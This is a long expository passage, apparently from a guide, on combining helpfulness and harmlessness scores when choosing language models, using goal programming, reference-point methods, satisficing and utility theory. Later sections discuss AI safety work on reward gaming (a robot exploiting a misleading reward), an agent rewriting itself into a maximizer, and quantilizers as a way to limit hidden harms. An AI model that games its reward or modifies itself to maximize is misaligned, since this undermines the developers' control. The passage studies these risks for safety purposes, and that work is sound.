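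Chebyshev goal programming looks only at the largest penalty:

minimize the larger of w₁ · n₁/k₁ and w₂ · n₂/k₂

With equal weights, B wins at 20. It also wins for any weight on helpfulness between about 0.29 and 0.71. With equal weights, it wins for every common target above 46, including the very high targets at which it loses when shortfalls are added. Jones and Tamiz recommend this form where balance matters, especially if several people each care most about a different goal.

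The drawback is that the other shortfalls stop mattering. With floors of 95, a model that scores 51 on both values has a worst shortfall of 44, so it beats a model that scores 50 on helpfulness and 90 on harmlessness, whose worst shortfall is 45. One point of helpfulness outweighs 39 points of harmlessness. González-Pachón and Romero describe a compromise, extended goal programming, which minimizes a mixture:

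(1 − λ) · worst shortfall + λ · total shortfall

The penalty takes the Chebyshev form at λ = 0 and the weighted form at λ = 1. With λ = 0.1, the first model's penalty is 0.9 · 44 + 0.1 · 88 = 48.4 and the second's is 0.9 · 45 + 0.1 · 50 = 45.5, so the second model ranks higher.

Jones and Tamiz report surveys comparing how often practitioners used priorities and weights. Before 1990, 75% of the applications used priorities and 25% used weights, and in the 1990s the split was 59% to 41%. They attribute the shift to the greater flexibility of weights and to a growing wish to compare goals directly. They found little practical use of the Chebyshev form.

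A closely related form has appeared in language-model training. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) considers several rules for combining scores on separate principles, including a weighted sum and a rule that maximizes the lowest score. When all scores share the same target and none reaches it, maximizing the lowest score is the same as minimizing the worst shortfall. But a rule that works well for choosing among finished models can still give poor results when used for training, as the Tchebycheff method did on IFEval.

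### When a worse model meets the targets

With floors of 45, B and D both have shortfalls of zero, so any of the three forms may return the dominated D. Exact targets of 45 are worse, because B then has a penalty of 10 for its two excesses of 5, while D has a penalty of 2 and wins outright.

Ogryczak and Lahoda (1992), in *Aspiration/Reservation-Based Decision Support*, argue that the most serious weakness of goal programming is that someone who sets attainable targets gets exactly those, even if something better is available. They also show that goal programming can return a dominated outcome when the targets are unattainable. In their example, there are two quantities to keep small, and the efficient outcomes lie on the line from (1, 2) to (2, 1). The targets are 0 for the first quantity, which no outcome reaches, and 3 for the second. Because the second target is too easy, goal programming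 may return (1, 3), which is as good as (1, 2) on the first quantity and worse on the second.

Critics emphasized this problem in the 1980s. González-Pachón and Romero reply that the critics were "making a mountain out of a molehill", because small additions solve it. Hannan's test, published in 1980, checks whether a solution is efficient. Masud and Hwang add a final priority level that maximizes the total excess over the targets. With floors of 45, B's excesses add up to 10 and D's to 2, so this level selects B.

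This second repair rules out dominated models, but low targets can still exclude B. With floors of 20, all four models meet both targets, so the final level determines the choice. The total excess is 70 for A and C, 60 for B and 52 for D. For models that meet every target, the total excess is the unweighted sum of the scores minus a constant, so the final level can't select B from these four, just as no weighted sum can.

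### Other objections

*An assessment of some criticisms of goal programming* (1985) calls the method highly controversial and tries to judge how severe its shortcomings are. Besides the inefficiency, three other complaints matter to someone who sets targets for a language model.

Shortfalls in different units can't be meaningfully added, as González-Pachón and Romero illustrate with kilos of potatoes and pints of beer. They usually divide each shortfall by its target. A helpfulness score of 63 against a minimum of 70 and a response of 165 words against a maximum of 150 then both miss their targets by 10%. This method fails if a target is zero, and Peng and colleagues set the border between safe and unsafe responses at zero.

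Percentages also mislead for scores learned from comparisons, because these scores have no fixed zero point. A model that scores 1 against a target of 2 is 50% short, but adding 100 to both numbers makes it only about 1% short. Dividing the shortfall by the difference between the best and worst attainable scores is safer, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change that difference.

A different problem with priority orders is that goals low in the order may have no effect. If harmlessness comes first with a target of 70, only model C meets that target, so the developer gets C whether the helpfulness target is 10 or 100. Amador and Romero tested more than twenty published applications for goals like this. According to González-Pachón and Romero, all but one of the applications had at least one priority level with no influence on the result, about half had two or more, and over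 a quarter of all the goals were redundant. They attribute this to too many priority levels, targets set close to the best possible value, and exact targets, all of which make ties at the higher levels rare. The remedy is to use few levels and moderate targets, then check whether changing a low-priority target changes the result.

A priority order also conflicts with the usual theory of utility, because a tiny fall below a target, such as from 70 to 69.9 in harmlessness, can outweigh any gain in helpfulness. González-Pachón and Romero answer that this is a fault only if the person choosing has no such threshold in mind, in which case one of the compensating forms is the right one.

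The third complaint is that using targets doesn't spare a developer from choosing weights. The formula for the weighted and Chebyshev forms contains w₁ and w₂, and k₁ and k₂ also act as weights. The complaint is correct, but the weights matter less than they did without targets. A model that meets every target has zero penalty under any weights, so the weights affect the choice only when no model meets every target. Even then, the choice may stay the same as the weights vary, as it did for B between 0.4 and 0.6. González-Pachón and Romero recommend varying the weights to check.

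They also question the assumption that each missing point matters equally. With a target of 90, a developer may regard a harmlessness of 20 as much more than twice as bad as a harmlessness of 55. Goal programming can express this with a penalty that gets steeper further from the target. Suppose each missing point adds 1 to the penalty down to a score of 50 and 3 below that. With floors of 90, A's penalty for harmlessness is then 40 + 3 · 30 = 130, C's penalty for helpfulness is the same, and B's two shortfalls add 40 each, for a total of 80. B now has the lowest penalty, whereas if every missing point added 1, A's penalty would be 70 and B's would still be 80.

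Charnes and Cooper built penalties of this kind in the 1970s, and also replaced single targets with ranges. In a model for the US Coast Guard, the goal was to monitor between 20% and 40% of oil transfers, with penalties of varying steepness outside that range. Each refinement describes what the developer wants more accurately, but gives the developer more numbers to choose.

### The target as a direction

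A distance to the target is smallest at the target, so minimizing it doesn't reward doing better than the target. Andrzej Wierzbicki, a Polish systems researcher, instead used a formula that keeps rewarding improvement beyond that point. Wierzbicki (1979), in *The Use of Reference Objectives in Multiobjective Optimization*, proved that with such a formula, any set of targets, attainable or not, can guide the choice to a Pareto-efficient outcome. Wierzbicki (1998), in *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*, sums up the change as "coming close or better".

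The resulting approach is the reference-point method, and the set of targets is the reference point. For values where more is better, the method chooses the option that gives the highest result for the following formula, known as an achievement function:

maximize minᵢ [(fᵢ(x) − gᵢ)/sᵢ] + ε · Σᵢ [(fᵢ(x) − gᵢ)/sᵢ]

The first term is the option's weakest result relative to the targets. The second is the sum of all its results relative to the targets, multiplied by ε, a small positive number. Each sᵢ converts a measure to a common scale. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) gives the same function with the signs reversed, for quantities to be minimized.

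The difference fᵢ(x) − gᵢ equals pᵢ − nᵢ, the excess minus the shortfall. Ogryczak and Lahoda use this to show that the method is goal programming, except that exceeding the target carries a negative penalty. Goal programmers had assumed that every penalty must be zero or more.

With ε = 0.01 and every sᵢ equal to 1, the scores for targets of 45 are:

- A: min(45, −25) + 0.01 · 20 = −24.8
- B: min(5, 5) + 0.01 · 10 = 5.1
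- C: min(−25, 45) + 0.01 · 20 = −24.8
- D: min(1, 1) + 0.01 · 2 = 1.02

B now beats D. It also wins with the targets that caused trouble before:

| Target on both values | Smallest total shortfall | Reference-point method |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | all four tie | B |
| 45 | B and D tie | B |
| 70 | B | B |
| 95 | A and C tie | B |

The method always returns a Pareto-efficient model, even if the developer sets the targets too low or too high. If one model dominates another, its minimum is at least as high and its sum is higher, so it gets a higher score.

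The method can also reach unsupported points. If the developer sets the targets at B's scores, 50 and 50, then B scores 0, while A, C and D each fall below a target and score less. More generally, if the targets match the scores of a Pareto-efficient model, every model with different scores misses at least one target and gets a negative minimum. The sum can reverse this only if a tiny loss on one value comes with a very large gain on another. Wierzbicki's 1979 paper cites a control-engineering problem with an irregular Pareto front, where varying the weights gave "disastrous results" and varying the targets worked reliably.

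### What the small number ε does

Without the sum, the method would sometimes accept a model that another one beats. If both targets are 45, a model scoring 50 and 50 and a model scoring 50 and 60 both have a minimum surplus of 5. The sum breaks the tie in favour of the second. Wierzbicki warns engineers to maximize the minimum alone only with extreme care, if at all, because such ties are common in practice.

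The size of ε determines how large a gain on another value must be to outweigh a loss on the weakest one. If the weakest result falls by 1 point and another rises by G points, the score changes by −1 + ε · (G − 1), which is positive only if G is greater than 1 + 1/ε. The gain must therefore be more than 101 points when ε = 0.01, and more than 11 when ε = 0.1. So this formula contains a hidden weight too, and a developer who leaves ε at a tiny default value has chosen to give the weakest value nearly absolute protection.

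The choice of ε also affects how near misses are ranked. In the earlier example of an arbitrary cutoff, one model scored 90 on helpfulness and 44.9 on harmlessness, and another scored 45 on both. With targets of 45 and ε = 0.01, the first scores −0.1 + 0.01 · 44.9 = 0.349 and the second scores 0, so the first ranks higher because its large gain in helpfulness outweighs its near miss. With ε = 0.001, the first scores about −0.055 and ranks below the second. Ogryczak and Lahoda avoid choosing ε by moving the sum to a second priority level, where it only breaks ties. They assume that people prefer any option that meets all the targets to any option that misses one. Under that assumption the second model should rank higher, but when the measures are noisy, choosing the first seems more sensible.

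### How the targets steer the choice

The table above shows the same winner for targets of 20, 45, 70 and 95 because raising both targets equally doesn't change the ranking. If the developer raises both by 10 points without changing the scales, each model's minimum falls by 10 and its sum falls by 20. In this simple version, only the gap between the two targets matters. B wins while the targets are within about 30 points of each other. A wins if the helpfulness target is higher than the harmlessness target by more than that, and C wins if it is lower by more than that.

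The choice of scales also affects the result. Wierzbicki suggests dividing each shortfall by the distance from the target to the best attainable value, so that each point counts for more when the target is more ambitious. Suppose the targets are 80 for helpfulness and 50 for harmlessness, and the best attainable score on both is 90. Without scaling, A and B almost tie, at −30.2 and −30.3. With scaling, A's 30-point shortfall in harmlessness is divided by 40, giving −0.75, while B's 30-point shortfall in helpfulness is divided by 10, giving −3, so A wins clearly. Wierzbicki argued in 1979 that choosing reasonable scales is not the same as choosing trade-offs, because measuring anything requires a scale. The intention is different, but in a close case like this one the scale decides the result, so a developer should check whether the choice changes under another reasonable scale.

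Researchers are still developing the method. *Preference-Based Estimation of Achievement Scalarising Function Parameters via Ordinal Regression* (2026) estimates the achievement function's parameters from a person's preferences, and notes that several earlier works found a single reference point too restrictive. *SURF* (2026), a paper on covering the Pareto front evenly, lists reference-point methods among the widely used ways to combine several objectives into one. It also names language-model alignment as a field that must balance such objectives.

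Wierzbicki (1980), in *A Mathematical Basis for Satisficing Decision Making*, explains the idea through a boss who sets target levels and a staff that prepares plans. If the targets are out of reach, the staff comes as close as it can. If they are just attainable, it meets them exactly. If there is room to do better, it improves the plan further before reporting back. The boss keeps control by changing the targets and doesn't have to state any weights.

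Goal programming matches the reference-point staff in the first two cases and differs in the third. Wierzbicki (1998) describes a satisficing staff as one that stops working once it has met the targets and starts "gossiping over drinks". With floors of 45, that staff may hand in D. The reference-point staff hands in B, because it keeps maximizing past the targets in the direction they set. But it would do so even if the boss meant that 45 was enough.

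## Whether to stop when a target is met

A developer who sets floors of 45 may want the best model that meets them, or may have no use for anything better. The word "satisficing" covers both attitudes. It stands for at least four rules, which select different models from the running example:

| Rule | Selected |
|---|---|
| Search until an option meets both floors of 45, then stop | B or D, whichever comes up first |
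| Keep harmlessness at 45 or more and maximize helpfulness | B |
| Treat all options that meet both floors as equally good | B or D |
| Aim for a band from 45 to 48 on both values | D |

B scores higher than D on both values, so a rule that may return D needs a justification. The justification could be that finding B takes too much effort, that the extra points are worthless, or that going above 48 does harm.

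### A stopping rule for costly search

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the social scientist Herbert Simon proposed the stopping rule as an alternative to the economic theory in which people know all their options and pick the best. He saw no evidence that people can do the computations this requires. In one of the paper's examples, someone selling a house regards $15,000 as acceptable. If the seller has to answer each offer before seeing the next, they never get to choose between $16,000 and $25,000, though an economist might object that $25,000 is better. Simon later called accepting a good enough option "satisficing", a blend of "satisfying" and "sufficing" (Wall, 2021, *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing*).

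Stopping at a target can greatly shorten a search. Simon tried this on two chess positions, in which sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ sequences. Looking for a clearly good move instead of the best one left fewer than 100 sequences to examine.

Maximization can also produce a stopping rule. Simon's appendix shows that a seller who knows the probabilities of future offers gets the highest expected price by accepting any offer above the expected value of waiting. Suppose one offer arrives on each of four days, any price from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and the seller must accept the last offer. The last offer averages 50, so on day three the seller should accept anything above 50. Such an offer comes half the time and averages 75, so reaching day three is worth 0.5 · 75 + 0.5 · 50 = 62.5. The seller should therefore accept anything above 62.5 on day two and, by the same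 calculation, anything above 69.5 on day one.

In 1961 the economist George Stigler proposed searching until the expected gain from looking further no longer exceeds the cost. Wall cites the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's reply that working out when to stop may take more knowledge and computation than maximizing without search costs. Simon's ordinary seller avoids the calculation by starting with a high price and adjusting it as offers come in. But in Wall's simulation of managers who raised their targets when good options were easy to find and lowered them when they were not, the targets oscillated as the managers' decisions became more interdependent. The targets sometimes fell below zero, and the managers searched more intensely.

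Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, studied satisficing where an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown chances of success. Their method gives each action the following score and picks the highest:

score = number of tries · (average reward so far − target)

With a target of 0.7, an action that has averaged 0.4 over seven tries scores −2.1 and one that has averaged 0.6 over two tries scores −0.2, so the agent tries the less tested action. With a target of 0.3, the scores are 0.7 and 0.6, so the agent stays with the action it has tested more, despite its lower average. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi prove that the agent eventually settles on actions above the target, if there are any. If the target is halfway between the average rewards of the best and second-best actions, the agent finds the best one and its total loss stays finite. If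 the target is lower, the agent may settle on a worse action and lose a little on every later try.

Each training run or sampled response costs the developer money, so stopping at D may save more than B's extra points are worth. But if the developer already has all four models and their scores, stopping at D saves nothing.

### Floors, indifference and bands

A method can set a floor on one value and maximize another, as *Safe RLHF* does. The floor rules out some tradeoffs that a weighted sum would allow, but the method still looks for the best remaining option.

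A model can be indifferent to differences between scores above a threshold and still maximize something, though not the score itself. A developer can write a function that gives 1 to every score of at least 45 and 0 to the rest, then have the model maximize the function's average. Simon used such two-valued functions to represent satisfactory and unsatisfactory outcomes. The developer could instead count scores in full up to 45 and ignore any excess. Neither function rewards going above 45, but only the second rewards improvements that still fall short of it.

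A band works similarly if it applies to each response. For example, if a summary should be 100 to 150 words long, a function can give its highest value inside that range and lower values outside it. If the band applies to an average, many ways of behaving may satisfy it, and the instruction doesn't rank them.

So most of these rules conflict with pushing each measure as high as possible, but they don't settle whether the model should maximize something else. Utility theory provides the best-known argument that it should.

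### The argument for maximizing

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed the argument in the 1940s. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. An assistant that answers as model A 30% of the time and as model B the rest is a lottery in this sense. The argument has four premises:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person choosing prefers one or finds them equally good.
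- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Independence: if X is better than Y, then a gamble that gives X with some probability is better than the same gamble with Y in place of X.

These assumptions imply that the person chooses as if maximizing the average of a single number, called utility. To construct this number, the proof assigns utility 1 to the best outcome, say a score of 90 on both values, and utility 0 to the worst, say a score of 0 on both. By continuity, B is exactly as good as a gamble that gives some chance of the best outcome and otherwise gives the worst. If that chance is 70%, B has a utility of 0.7. Suppose the corresponding chance for both A and C is 60%. By independence, a coin toss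 between A and C is as good as a coin toss between their equivalent gambles, which gives a 60% chance of the best outcome overall. B is equivalent to a 70% chance, so B is better than the coin toss.

If preferences are complete and transitive, comparing options always gives a consistent ranking. Only the zero point and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as with temperature scales.

### What the theorem leaves open

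The person in this example prefers B to the coin toss. No weighted sum of the value measures ranks B higher, because the coin toss has the higher averages. The theorem requires people to maximize average utility, but utility doesn't have to be a weighted sum of those measures.

A weighted sum needs further assumptions. Suppose one coin toss decides between A (90, 20) and C (20, 90), and another decides between a model that scores 90 on both values and one that scores 20 on both. In both tosses, helpfulness is equally likely to be 90 or 20, and so is harmlessness. The two tosses therefore have the same expected weighted sum, whatever the weights. A developer who thinks a response is only as good as its lower score prefers the second toss, since the first always gives a response that scores 20 on one value. Someone who mainly wants to avoid responses that are bad in both respects prefers the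 first. Both preferences satisfy the four premises.

Nor does utility have to keep rising with each measure. Suppose points count equally up to 70 and not at all above that:

utility = min(helpfulness, 70) + min(harmlessness, 70)

A and C then have a utility of 90, B has 100 and D has 92. Each utility is 140 minus the corresponding total shortfall from goal programming, so maximizing this utility is the same as minimizing the total shortfall. Simon defended thresholds partly as a rough approximation to a utility that rises more and more slowly.

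The theorem is therefore compatible with either method in this guide. The developer can use it to check targets for consistency, and some common kinds of target fail.

### Hard floors and incomparable values

A hard floor conflicts with continuity. Suppose a developer won't accept any risk of harmlessness below 45, whatever the gain in helpfulness. The developer prefers a model at (90, 50) to B, and B to A. Continuity then requires some gamble between (90, 50) and A to be exactly as good as B, but this developer rejects even a one-in-a-billion chance of A, so no single utility function can represent the developer's preferences.

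The other three premises still lead to a kind of maximization with strict priorities, as in lexicographic goal programming. The developer first minimizes the probability of falling below the floor and considers helpfulness only to break ties. But two language models will hardly ever have exactly the same risk, so helpfulness would almost never affect the choice.

Most developers would probably accept a tiny risk to get a much more useful assistant. If moving from B to (90, 50) adds 1 unit of utility and the highest acceptable risk of A is one in a million, then A is about a million units worse than B. This exchange rate is extreme, but it satisfies continuity.

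A limit on the share of failures, such as the 5% in Entesari and Fazlyab's experiments, conflicts with the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Suppose a developer can choose between a cautious model that never falls below the floor and a more helpful one that does so on 5% of prompts. Both are within the limit, so the developer chooses the more helpful one. Now suppose the chosen model handles only half the traffic, and another system handles the rest with a failure rate of 6%. The overall rate is 5.5% with the more helpful model and 3% with the cautious one, so the developer has to choose the cautious one. The choice has reversed because of failures that the developer's decision doesn't affect. Under expected utility, an extra failure is equally bad in both situations. A share limit makes more sense as an outside requirement, such as a contract term, than as a way to express how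 bad a failure is.

Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, call completeness and transitivity "the two classical tenets of rationality". Simon objected that a complete ranking "does not tolerate the incomparability of oranges and apples". A person comparing two jobs by salary, climate and prestige may have no common unit for the three, and members of a group may rank the options differently. Simon proposed setting a minimum for each value and accepting any option that meets every minimum.

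A small improvement can show whether a developer finds two models equally good or can't compare them. Suppose the developer has no preference between A (90, 20) and C (20, 90), where the first score is helpfulness. If A and C are equally good, raising A's helpfulness to 91 should make the developer prefer A. If the developer still has no preference, the two are incomparable and completeness fails. Defenders of completeness can reply that the developer has to release some model, and that this choice reveals a preference. But someone can choose without having a preference, and the choice may not predict the next one.

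Incomplete preferences can lead to bad sequences of choices. A developer might replace the improved A with C, because neither is better, and later replace C with the original A for the same reason. The developer has then lost a point of helpfulness and gained nothing. A developer can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one already given up. Floors alone don't prevent such losses, since they also allow a switch from B to D.

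### Gambling to reach a threshold

Preferences can satisfy all four premises and still be foolish. Suppose an agent maximizes the probability of scoring at least 45. It can take a certain 44 or gamble on a 10% chance of 45 and a 90% chance of 0. Only the gamble can reach 45, so the agent gambles, even though this lowers its expected score from 44 to 4.5.

The fault lies in a utility function that treats 44 and 0 as equally bad. A sure score of s is better than a chance p of reaching the target, with zero utility otherwise, whenever the utility of s is greater than p. How willing the agent is to gamble therefore depends on how utility rises toward the target:

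| Utility function | Utility of 44 | Chance of 45 that justifies the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 below 45, 1 from 45 up | 0 | any |
| rises evenly from 0 at 40 to 1 at 45 | 0.8 | over 80% |
| rises evenly from 0 at 0 to 1 at 45 | 0.98 | over 98% |

The middle function only moves the problem to lower levels, because an agent with a sure 40 would still accept any gamble. The last function avoids the problem by giving credit for every point up to the target.

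Yes-or-no rewards have the shape in the first row. A model that maximizes the share of responses scoring at least 45 gains nothing from a decent 44 on a hard prompt, so it does better to try a risky response that has even a small chance of reaching 45. A developer who uses a pass mark in training should give partial credit below it, unless a response that just misses the mark is worthless.

Another remedy is to fix the probability and maximize the level. *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-Based Markov Decision Processes* (2017) notes that Amazon optimizes the 99.9% quantile of its cloud services because it wants nearly all customers to be satisfied, which a good average doesn't guarantee. Suppose the developer has an agent maximize the score it reaches with at least 99% probability. The agent takes the sure option, which guarantees 44, because the gamble guarantees only 0 at that probability.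 The rule's weakness is that it ignores how bad the remaining 1% of outcomes are.

### Why a satisficer might become a maximizer

Some AI safety researchers hoped that an agent with a modest target would be safer than a maximizer, since it would have no reason to gather unlimited resources. Armstrong (2011) argued against this in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. He defined a satisficer as an agent that is content once its expected utility reaches a set level. If its utility is the number of paperclips it makes and its target is nine, it can stop once it is 90% sure it has made ten.

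The argument compares two ways to reach the target. A maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes takes another, so

expected utility with a maximizer at work ≥ expected utility with a satisficer at work

An agent that can rewrite itself may find it easier to become a maximizer than to work out a complicated plan, and its target gives it no reason not to. But a satisficer finds all options above its target equally acceptable, so this shows only that it would accept the change. The word "want" in the title is too strong for the general case.

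A commenter on the essay gave an example where a satisficer has to become a maximizer, or act like one, to meet its target. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9 or refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer she will take the 9, so her expected result before the toss is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would wait for the 10 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9. She can get that result by rewriting herself as a maximizer or by committing in advance to refuse the 9, as a maximizer would.

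The example depends on applying the target to the average. If Sally instead counts at most 9 paperclips in each outcome, the 10 is worth no more than the 9 and both strategies give 8.5, so she has no reason to change. Another comment gives a more extreme case, a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. The average is 10, which meets a target of 9, but if each outcome is capped at 9, the gamble is worth almost nothing.

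Armstrong replied that an agent with capped utility is already a maximizer of a function with an upper limit. Such an agent may never stop working, because it can always raise the probability that it has met the target. Armstrong's example is an agent that keeps recounting the paperclips it already has. Capping utility removes the reason to make more paperclips, but it doesn't limit the effort the agent spends making sure it has enough. To limit that effort, the developer has to penalize it or restrict the agent's actions in some other way.

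Having several targets weakens the argument somewhat. An agent that maximizes helpfulness alone picks A, which misses a harmlessness floor of 45, so a satisficer with floors on both values can't meet its targets by becoming that kind of maximizer. Armstrong answered that two targets can be reduced to one by finding each value's surplus over its floor and requiring the smaller surplus to be positive on average. This is incorrect when the targets are on averages. The coin toss between A and C meets both floors on average, but the smaller surplus is 20 − 45 = −25 whichever way the coin lands, so its average is also −25. The reduction works if the agent averages each value first and then takes the smaller surplus. Armstrong's worry then applies to an agent that maximizes this combined number.

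### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different limit, on how strongly an agent selects among its options. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her proposal, an agent called a quantilizer. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the actions a human might take, with their usual probabilities. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of these at random, in proportion to its base probability. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best 10%.

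This limits harm that the utility function leaves out. Dropping the other actions makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before. If every action a has a hidden cost c(a) that is never negative, then

expected cost = Σ P(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ [P₀(a)/q] · c(a) = (1/q) · expected cost under the base distribution

Here P₀ is the base distribution and P is the quantilizer's. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and one with q = 0.01 has at most 100 times. The bound holds even when no one knows which actions are costly. Taylor also showed that no strategy with the same guarantee for every possible cost function achieves higher expected utility.

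The bound also answers part of Armstrong's argument. Building an unrestricted maximizer can be a good way to reach a target, but if people would do so in only one case out of a million, a quantilizer that uses their behavior as its base distribution, with q = 0.01, would do so in at most one case out of 10,000.

Simon's stopping rule produces a quantilizer when the options are random samples from a base model. Suppose 2% of the base model's responses meet both floors, and the developer draws responses until one passes. Each passing response becomes 50 times as likely as it was under the base model, and failing responses are never chosen. This is a quantilizer with q = 0.02 and a utility of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If only one response in 10,000 meets the floors, each passing response becomes 10,000 times as likely. Stopping therefore has a safety benefit when the base model often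 reaches the target, but not when the target is extreme.

The usual KL penalty protects less well against rare harms than a quantilizer does. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 makes every remaining response 20 times as likely, which gives a KL divergence of ln 20, or about 3. A model could produce a one-in-a-million response 20% of the time, making it 200,000 times as likely, with a divergence of only about 2.3 (0.2 · ln(200,000) + 0.8 · ln(0.8)). If that response is the harmful one, the expected harm can also rise 200,000-fold.

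The guarantee is useful only if the base distribution already has a low expected cost, because the bound is a multiple of that cost. MIRI notes that quantilizers also do poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. If an agent quantilizes each of ten steps separately with q = 0.1, some sequence of ten actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilizing the whole sequence at once keeps the factor at 10, but the agent then has to compare complete plans.

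*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines the case where the developer's stated utility omits a part that can only do harm. If this part reduces the true utility of human demonstrations by at most k on average, imitating them guarantees at least their average stated utility minus k. A quantilizer guarantees at least its own average stated utility minus k/q. With k = 1 and q = 0.1, the quantilizer has to gain more than 9 points of stated utility over imitation before its guarantee is better. If the omitted part can be good or bad without limit, only imitation has any guarantee. If the harm has a known maximum but the hidden benefit has none, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full maximization.

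Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with a misleading reward. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and the maximizing agent leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers did better than maximizers on the true objective in all three tasks. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly did better than imitation with the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in a driving task and in a pinball game, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. Carey's quantilizers learned from a limited number of demonstrations, so they only approximated the ideal ones, but these results still give only weak support for using the method where good demonstrations already exist.

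### Agents that aim for a band

A quantilizer has no target level, so it picks from the best 10% of options even if the worst one would be good enough. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024), the developer instead specifies a set of acceptable average results, called the aspiration set, and the agent has to make its expected total fall inside it. The set can cover several measures at once, and the agent never combines them into one score. In one example, the agent should buy ten pieces of fruit, oranges or apples in any mixture, for at most one euro each.

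*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes the simplest case, in which the aspiration is a single target for the average of one quantity. If one action is worth 4 and another 9, an agent can average 6 by taking the first with a probability of 60% and the second with a probability of 40%, since 0.6 · 4 + 0.4 · 9 = 6. The full algorithm also handles target ranges and decisions with many steps.

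The method begins by working backward from the end of the task to find the feasibility sets, which are the expected totals attainable from each state and after each action. With one measure, each set is a range from the lowest to the highest attainable expected total. With two measures, it may be a polygon with many corners, so Dima and colleagues replace it with a triangle inside it, whose corners are the expected totals of three fixed policies. With d measures, they need d + 1 such policies, and they prove that suitable ones exist whenever the aspiration is attainable.

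The agent then works forward. In each state, it gives each action it is considering its own aspiration by shifting the current aspiration into the range that the action can attain, and shrinking it if necessary. It then chooses probabilities for the actions so that the average of their aspirations, weighted by those probabilities, stays inside the current aspiration.

Suppose the aspiration is [5, 7], action a can yield any average in [4, 10], and action b any average in [0, 5]. The agent would like to take b for some other reason, perhaps because it has fewer side effects. If the algorithm halves the width of the aspiration from 2 to 1, the closest range that fits b is [4, 5]. For a, the range [5.5, 6.5] fits without shifting. If the agent takes b with probability p, the mixture runs from

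4p + 5.5(1 − p) = 5.5 − 1.5p to 5p + 6.5(1 − p) = 6.5 − 1.5p

The lower end must be at least 5, so p can be at most 1/3. The upper end is then 6, safely below 7.

The amount of shrinking determines how much freedom the agent has now and how much it keeps for later:

| Width of the new aspirations | For b | For a | Highest probability of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (no shrinking) | [3, 5] | [5, 7] | 0 |
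| 1 (half) | [4, 5] | [5.5, 6.5] | 1/3 |
| 0 (a single point) | 5 | 6 | 1 |

If the target is a single point, the agent may take b every time, but then it has to average exactly 5, the most that b can yield, and has no choice left in later steps.

After the agent acts, it passes the aspiration on to the next state. Suppose it took b with the aspiration [4, 5]. Action b is equally likely to lead to a state where the agent can average anything in [0, 4] or one where it can average anything in [0, 6]. The aspiration's midpoint, 4.5, is 90% of the way up b's range of [0, 5], so the algorithm picks the points 90% of the way up the new ranges, 3.6 and 5.4. Their average is again 4.5. Placing the old width of 1 around these points gives [3.1, 4.1] and [4.9, 5.9]. The first range goes above 4, the maximum attainable in that state, so the algorithm shrinks it to [3.2, 4]. The two ranges then average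 to [4.05, 4.95], which lies inside [4, 5].

Each step keeps the aspiration attainable and keeps the overall average within the previous aspiration. An agent that starts with an attainable aspiration is therefore guaranteed to fulfil it on average. Planning time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states, but Dima and colleagues have only experimental evidence for how long it takes to find the fixed policies.

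An upper limit also blocks the route in Armstrong's argument. Handing the task to a maximizer would fail, because the maximizer would take a and aim for 10, which is outside [5, 7]. But the limit applies only to the listed measures, and an agent could produce a moderate total by harmful means. Dima and colleagues address this by using the freedom the agent still has to choose between actions. For example, it can favour actions that resemble a default policy, or avoid states from which a malfunction could make events very unpredictable. The researchers advise against simply minimizing these risk scores, because that would be maximization again with a different measure. Instead, the agent picks at random, with lower-risk actions more likely.

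The guarantee requires a complete model of the environment, with a finite number of states, known probabilities and no way to return to an earlier state. A language model acting as an agent on the open internet has no such model. Dima and colleagues suggest learning the attainable ranges from experience instead, and report encouraging preliminary experiments with one measure. But learned ranges contain errors, so the guarantee would no longer be exact.

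The guarantee also covers only averages, so the coin toss between A and C can fulfil an aspiration of 45 to 60 on both values. Dima and colleagues' method lets the developer prevent this by adding a measure that is 1 when a response scores at least 45 on both values and 0 otherwise. The average of this measure is the probability that a response scores at least 45 on both, and the developer can require it to be at least 0.95. B scores 1, and the coin toss scores 0 because neither A nor C reaches 45 on both.

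## Asking people for weights and for targets

All of these rules need people to supply weights or targets, and people make predictable errors when they do, even if they answer honestly. Decision analysts have measured the errors in weights since the 1970s, mostly by asking about things like cars, apartments and jobs. Some of their results are also relevant to targets.

Suppose a developer has to choose among three new models that differ much more in helpfulness than in harmlessness:

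| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| E | 90 | 85 |
| F | 75 | 88 |
| G | 20 | 90 |

### Importance, swings and trade-offs

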